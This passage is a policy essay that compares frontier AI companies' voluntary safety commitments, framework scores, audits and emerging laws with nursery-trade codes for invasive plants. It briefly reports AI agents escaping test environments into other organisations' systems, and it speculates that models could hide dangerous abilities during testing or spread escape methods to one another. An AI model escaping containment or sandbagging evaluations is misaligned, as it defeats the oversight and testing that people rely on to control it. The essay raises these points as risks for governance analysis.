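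Other writers have compared AI to invasive species. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone use Florida's Burmese pythons, which pet owners probably introduced by abandoning them, to think about how to regulate abandoned robots and vehicles controlled by AI. TechRadar reports on a study that likens evolvable AI systems to an invasive species. Nobody seems to have compared the nursery trade's codes with AI developers' promises.

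The nursery trade is only one analogy for AI development and deserves limited weight. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet and AI law. The nursery record is most useful for predicting how businesses respond to a promise of a given design, because in both industries the response depends on costs, competition and checks. It does not show how likely an AI disaster is, and even its evidence on voluntary codes comes from only a few programmes.

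### The main promises

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws and publish reports on what their models can do. The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, much as nurseries that adopted the St. Louis code agreed to assess only plants new to North America.

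Twenty companies have signed a second set of commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify and manage severe risks. No nursery code includes a commitment as expensive. The nearest equivalent would be a promise to withdraw any plant that proved invasive, however well it sold.

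The latest American agreement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its provisions for internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that the head of Meta wrote it, and adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that in December several of the same companies also accepted ten broad principles drafted by a British foundation.

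### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores signatories on evidence that they kept the 2023 commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the text of companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more generally.

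| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | Safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' own public documents, to the end of 2024 | The published frameworks | Public documents, news reports and a company survey, to June 2026 |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each from 0% to 100% | Letter grades from seven experts, based on 37 indicators |
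| Middle result | Mean 53% | Median 18% | D- (fifth of nine) |
| Range | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) | F (three companies) to C+ (Anthropic) |

The two percentages are not comparable. The average White House signatory had published evidence for 16 of the 30 indicators. Stelling and colleagues set a much harder test, because they compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it.

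A good score also doesn't show that a commitment changed anything. All 16 signatories reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could hardly fail the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images. Many Bay Area nurseries were similarly taking some of the St. Louis measures without having heard of the code.

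The scorers were not entirely neutral. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so the institute's grades partly reflect agreement with that policy. All three studies depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they resemble the surveys of nursery owners more than the checks of what shops had on sale.

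### Awareness and wording

Ignorance of voluntary commitments was a serious obstacle for nurseries, but it matters little for leading AI developers. Hardly any Bay Area nurseries knew of the St. Louis codes, whereas seven of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index had signed the Seoul commitments.

Some signatories nevertheless failed to keep even the simplest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 had not done so. By June 2026, two years after the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

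A missing framework is easy to spot, but most of the other promises are much harder to check. Two members of Wang's team independently scored every company on every indicator of the White House commitments and agreed 76% of the time. Since about half the final scores were positive, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

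The frameworks are often no clearer. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most used words such as "severe" without defining them. Many also wrote that they "may" take an important step, rather than that they "will". Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research. The next version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Nobody outside the company could tell when it had crossed that threshold, whereas a Californian volunteer can see whether feathergrass is on a shelf.

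### Outside audits

Regular checks probably helped the Dutch and Californian plant programmes succeed, and most AI developers have not promised any. Seven of the 12 frameworks do not mention an internal audit. G42 made the firmest commitment to outside checks, promising an audit every year. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

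*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outsiders to check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is often unclear. The companies that signed the September agreement have accepted part of this idea. Each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

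These audits could achieve as little as certification did for the chemical industry's emissions if the auditors only confirm that a company followed its own procedures. It would be more useful to test whether an intruder could steal the weights or an agent could get out of its test environment, because such tests measure the outcome directly.

### The expensive promises

Belgian growers kept their most valuable plants off the consensus list, but AI developers began by promising the most expensive step, a unilateral pause if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

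xAI's framework changed at a particularly awkward time. A draft from February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a developer that wanted to keep a profitable model on sale would have done the same. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on its test results that the company had promised.

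Anthropic handled its own retreat better, publishing a long explanation when it removed its promise of a unilateral pause in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Some American nursery owners took a similar position on invasive plants. The position is reasonable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. But the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide, and no company has offered to go first.

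Protecting weights from theft is also expensive, and this White House commitment bears most directly on escape. Companies averaged only 17% on it, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies imply 17%.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some companies may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, so this result is less damning than it looks. Still, the public cannot tell which companies kept the commitment.

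### Where the comparison fails

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are few and visible. In that respect they are more like the large chains in California, which kept their pledge to PlantRight, than like the independent shops. There was a similar divide in the White House study, where members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of six leading developers, averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Both results are encouraging for promises that are specific and inexpensive to keep. But Home Depot could stop selling one grass with little effect on its sales, whereas a developer that withholds its best model gives up its main product.

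Unlike nurseries, developers can also test a model before release and, if it runs only on their own servers, withdraw it afterwards. Officials could not recall a shrub already growing in thousands of gardens, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Testing before release is not enough, however, because a model can cause trouble while the developer is still testing or using it internally. In 2026 AI agents at more than one developer got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time. Unlike a plant list, which needs to work only at the point of sale, a commitment on AI agents has to apply before the first internal use.

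Another difference is that garden shrubs often spread slowly, while an AI model's abilities can be out of date within months. Belgium's code allowed a new list every three years, which would be far too slow for AI. Naver, a South Korean company, plans to reassess its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. Most of the other frameworks set no clear schedule.

The possible harm from AI is also much larger. Stelling and colleagues warn of damage that could be global or irreversible, such as AI helping someone to make a biological weapon. Under Springborn and colleagues' break-even rule for plants, damage 1,000 times greater for the same benefit would make the acceptable probability of that damage 1,000 times smaller. AI's benefits may also be far greater than those of any garden plant, and nobody has reliable figures for AI's benefits or harms. Still, a code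 that most companies follow most of the time could be inadequate for frontier AI even if it is good enough for shrubs.

An AI agent can also act on its own. Unlike a plant, it might hide a dangerous ability during a test, which would make screening less reliable than its past accuracy suggested. TechRadar points out that AI systems can share learned behaviour immediately, so if one found a way to escape human control, others could copy it. A single failure could therefore spread much faster than barberry.

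### Developers that sign nothing

DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments or published safety frameworks, and both release the weights of capable models. They may be free riders, because customers can switch to their models when a signatory delays a release for more testing, and because both companies benefit if other developers' caution makes the public trust AI.

This description is only partly fair. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese developers operate under binding national rules as well as voluntary standards. Alibaba also scored slightly higher in the institute's index than xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Signatories sometimes publish their model weights too, as Mistral does for many of its models.

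The case for publishing model weights is strong. Outside researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and a small firm can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Most uses of open models are harmless, as most garden plants are.

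The risk from releasing an open model depends on what is already available. If people can download several models with the same abilities, one more adds little danger, just as one more nursery selling an already widespread shrub adds little to its spread. The first open model with a seriously dangerous ability is more like the first sale of a new pond weed. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can often remove its safeguards with further training.

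It therefore makes sense to judge a release by how much risk it adds, but developers can abuse this test. When Google DeepMind decides whether to deploy a model, its framework lets the company consider how much the model adds to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer did this, each could release something slightly more dangerous than the last model and call the increase small. A fixed limit would prevent this, but companies are unlikely to keep to one voluntarily while their rivals ignore it.

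### From promises to law

City Journal argues for self-regulation because statutes go out of date faster than the technology they govern. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the September agreement a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions unanswered. Wisconsin's plant list, unrevised since 2015, supports City Journal's argument. But a law that requires companies to test, report and submit to audits doesn't have to name particular models, so it should go out of date more slowly than a list of plants.

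The US Congress has not agreed on a law for frontier AI, and President Trump opposes one. By December 2026 several states and the European Union had gone further:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.
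- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also requires published frameworks, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in any state.
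- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's approach shares a weakness with the St. Louis sign-up form. The state can fine a developer for breaking a framework that the developer wrote itself, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will". What counts as a violation is also unclear, and the fines may be too small to matter. If a new model earned a hypothetical $10 million a week, a company would lose more from a week's delay than from the maximum fine. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million.

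The European system is the closest to what Hulme and colleagues recommended for nurseries, because it combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe.

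The Commission's powers are weakest over published model weights. It can stop a company from offering the model in Europe, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.
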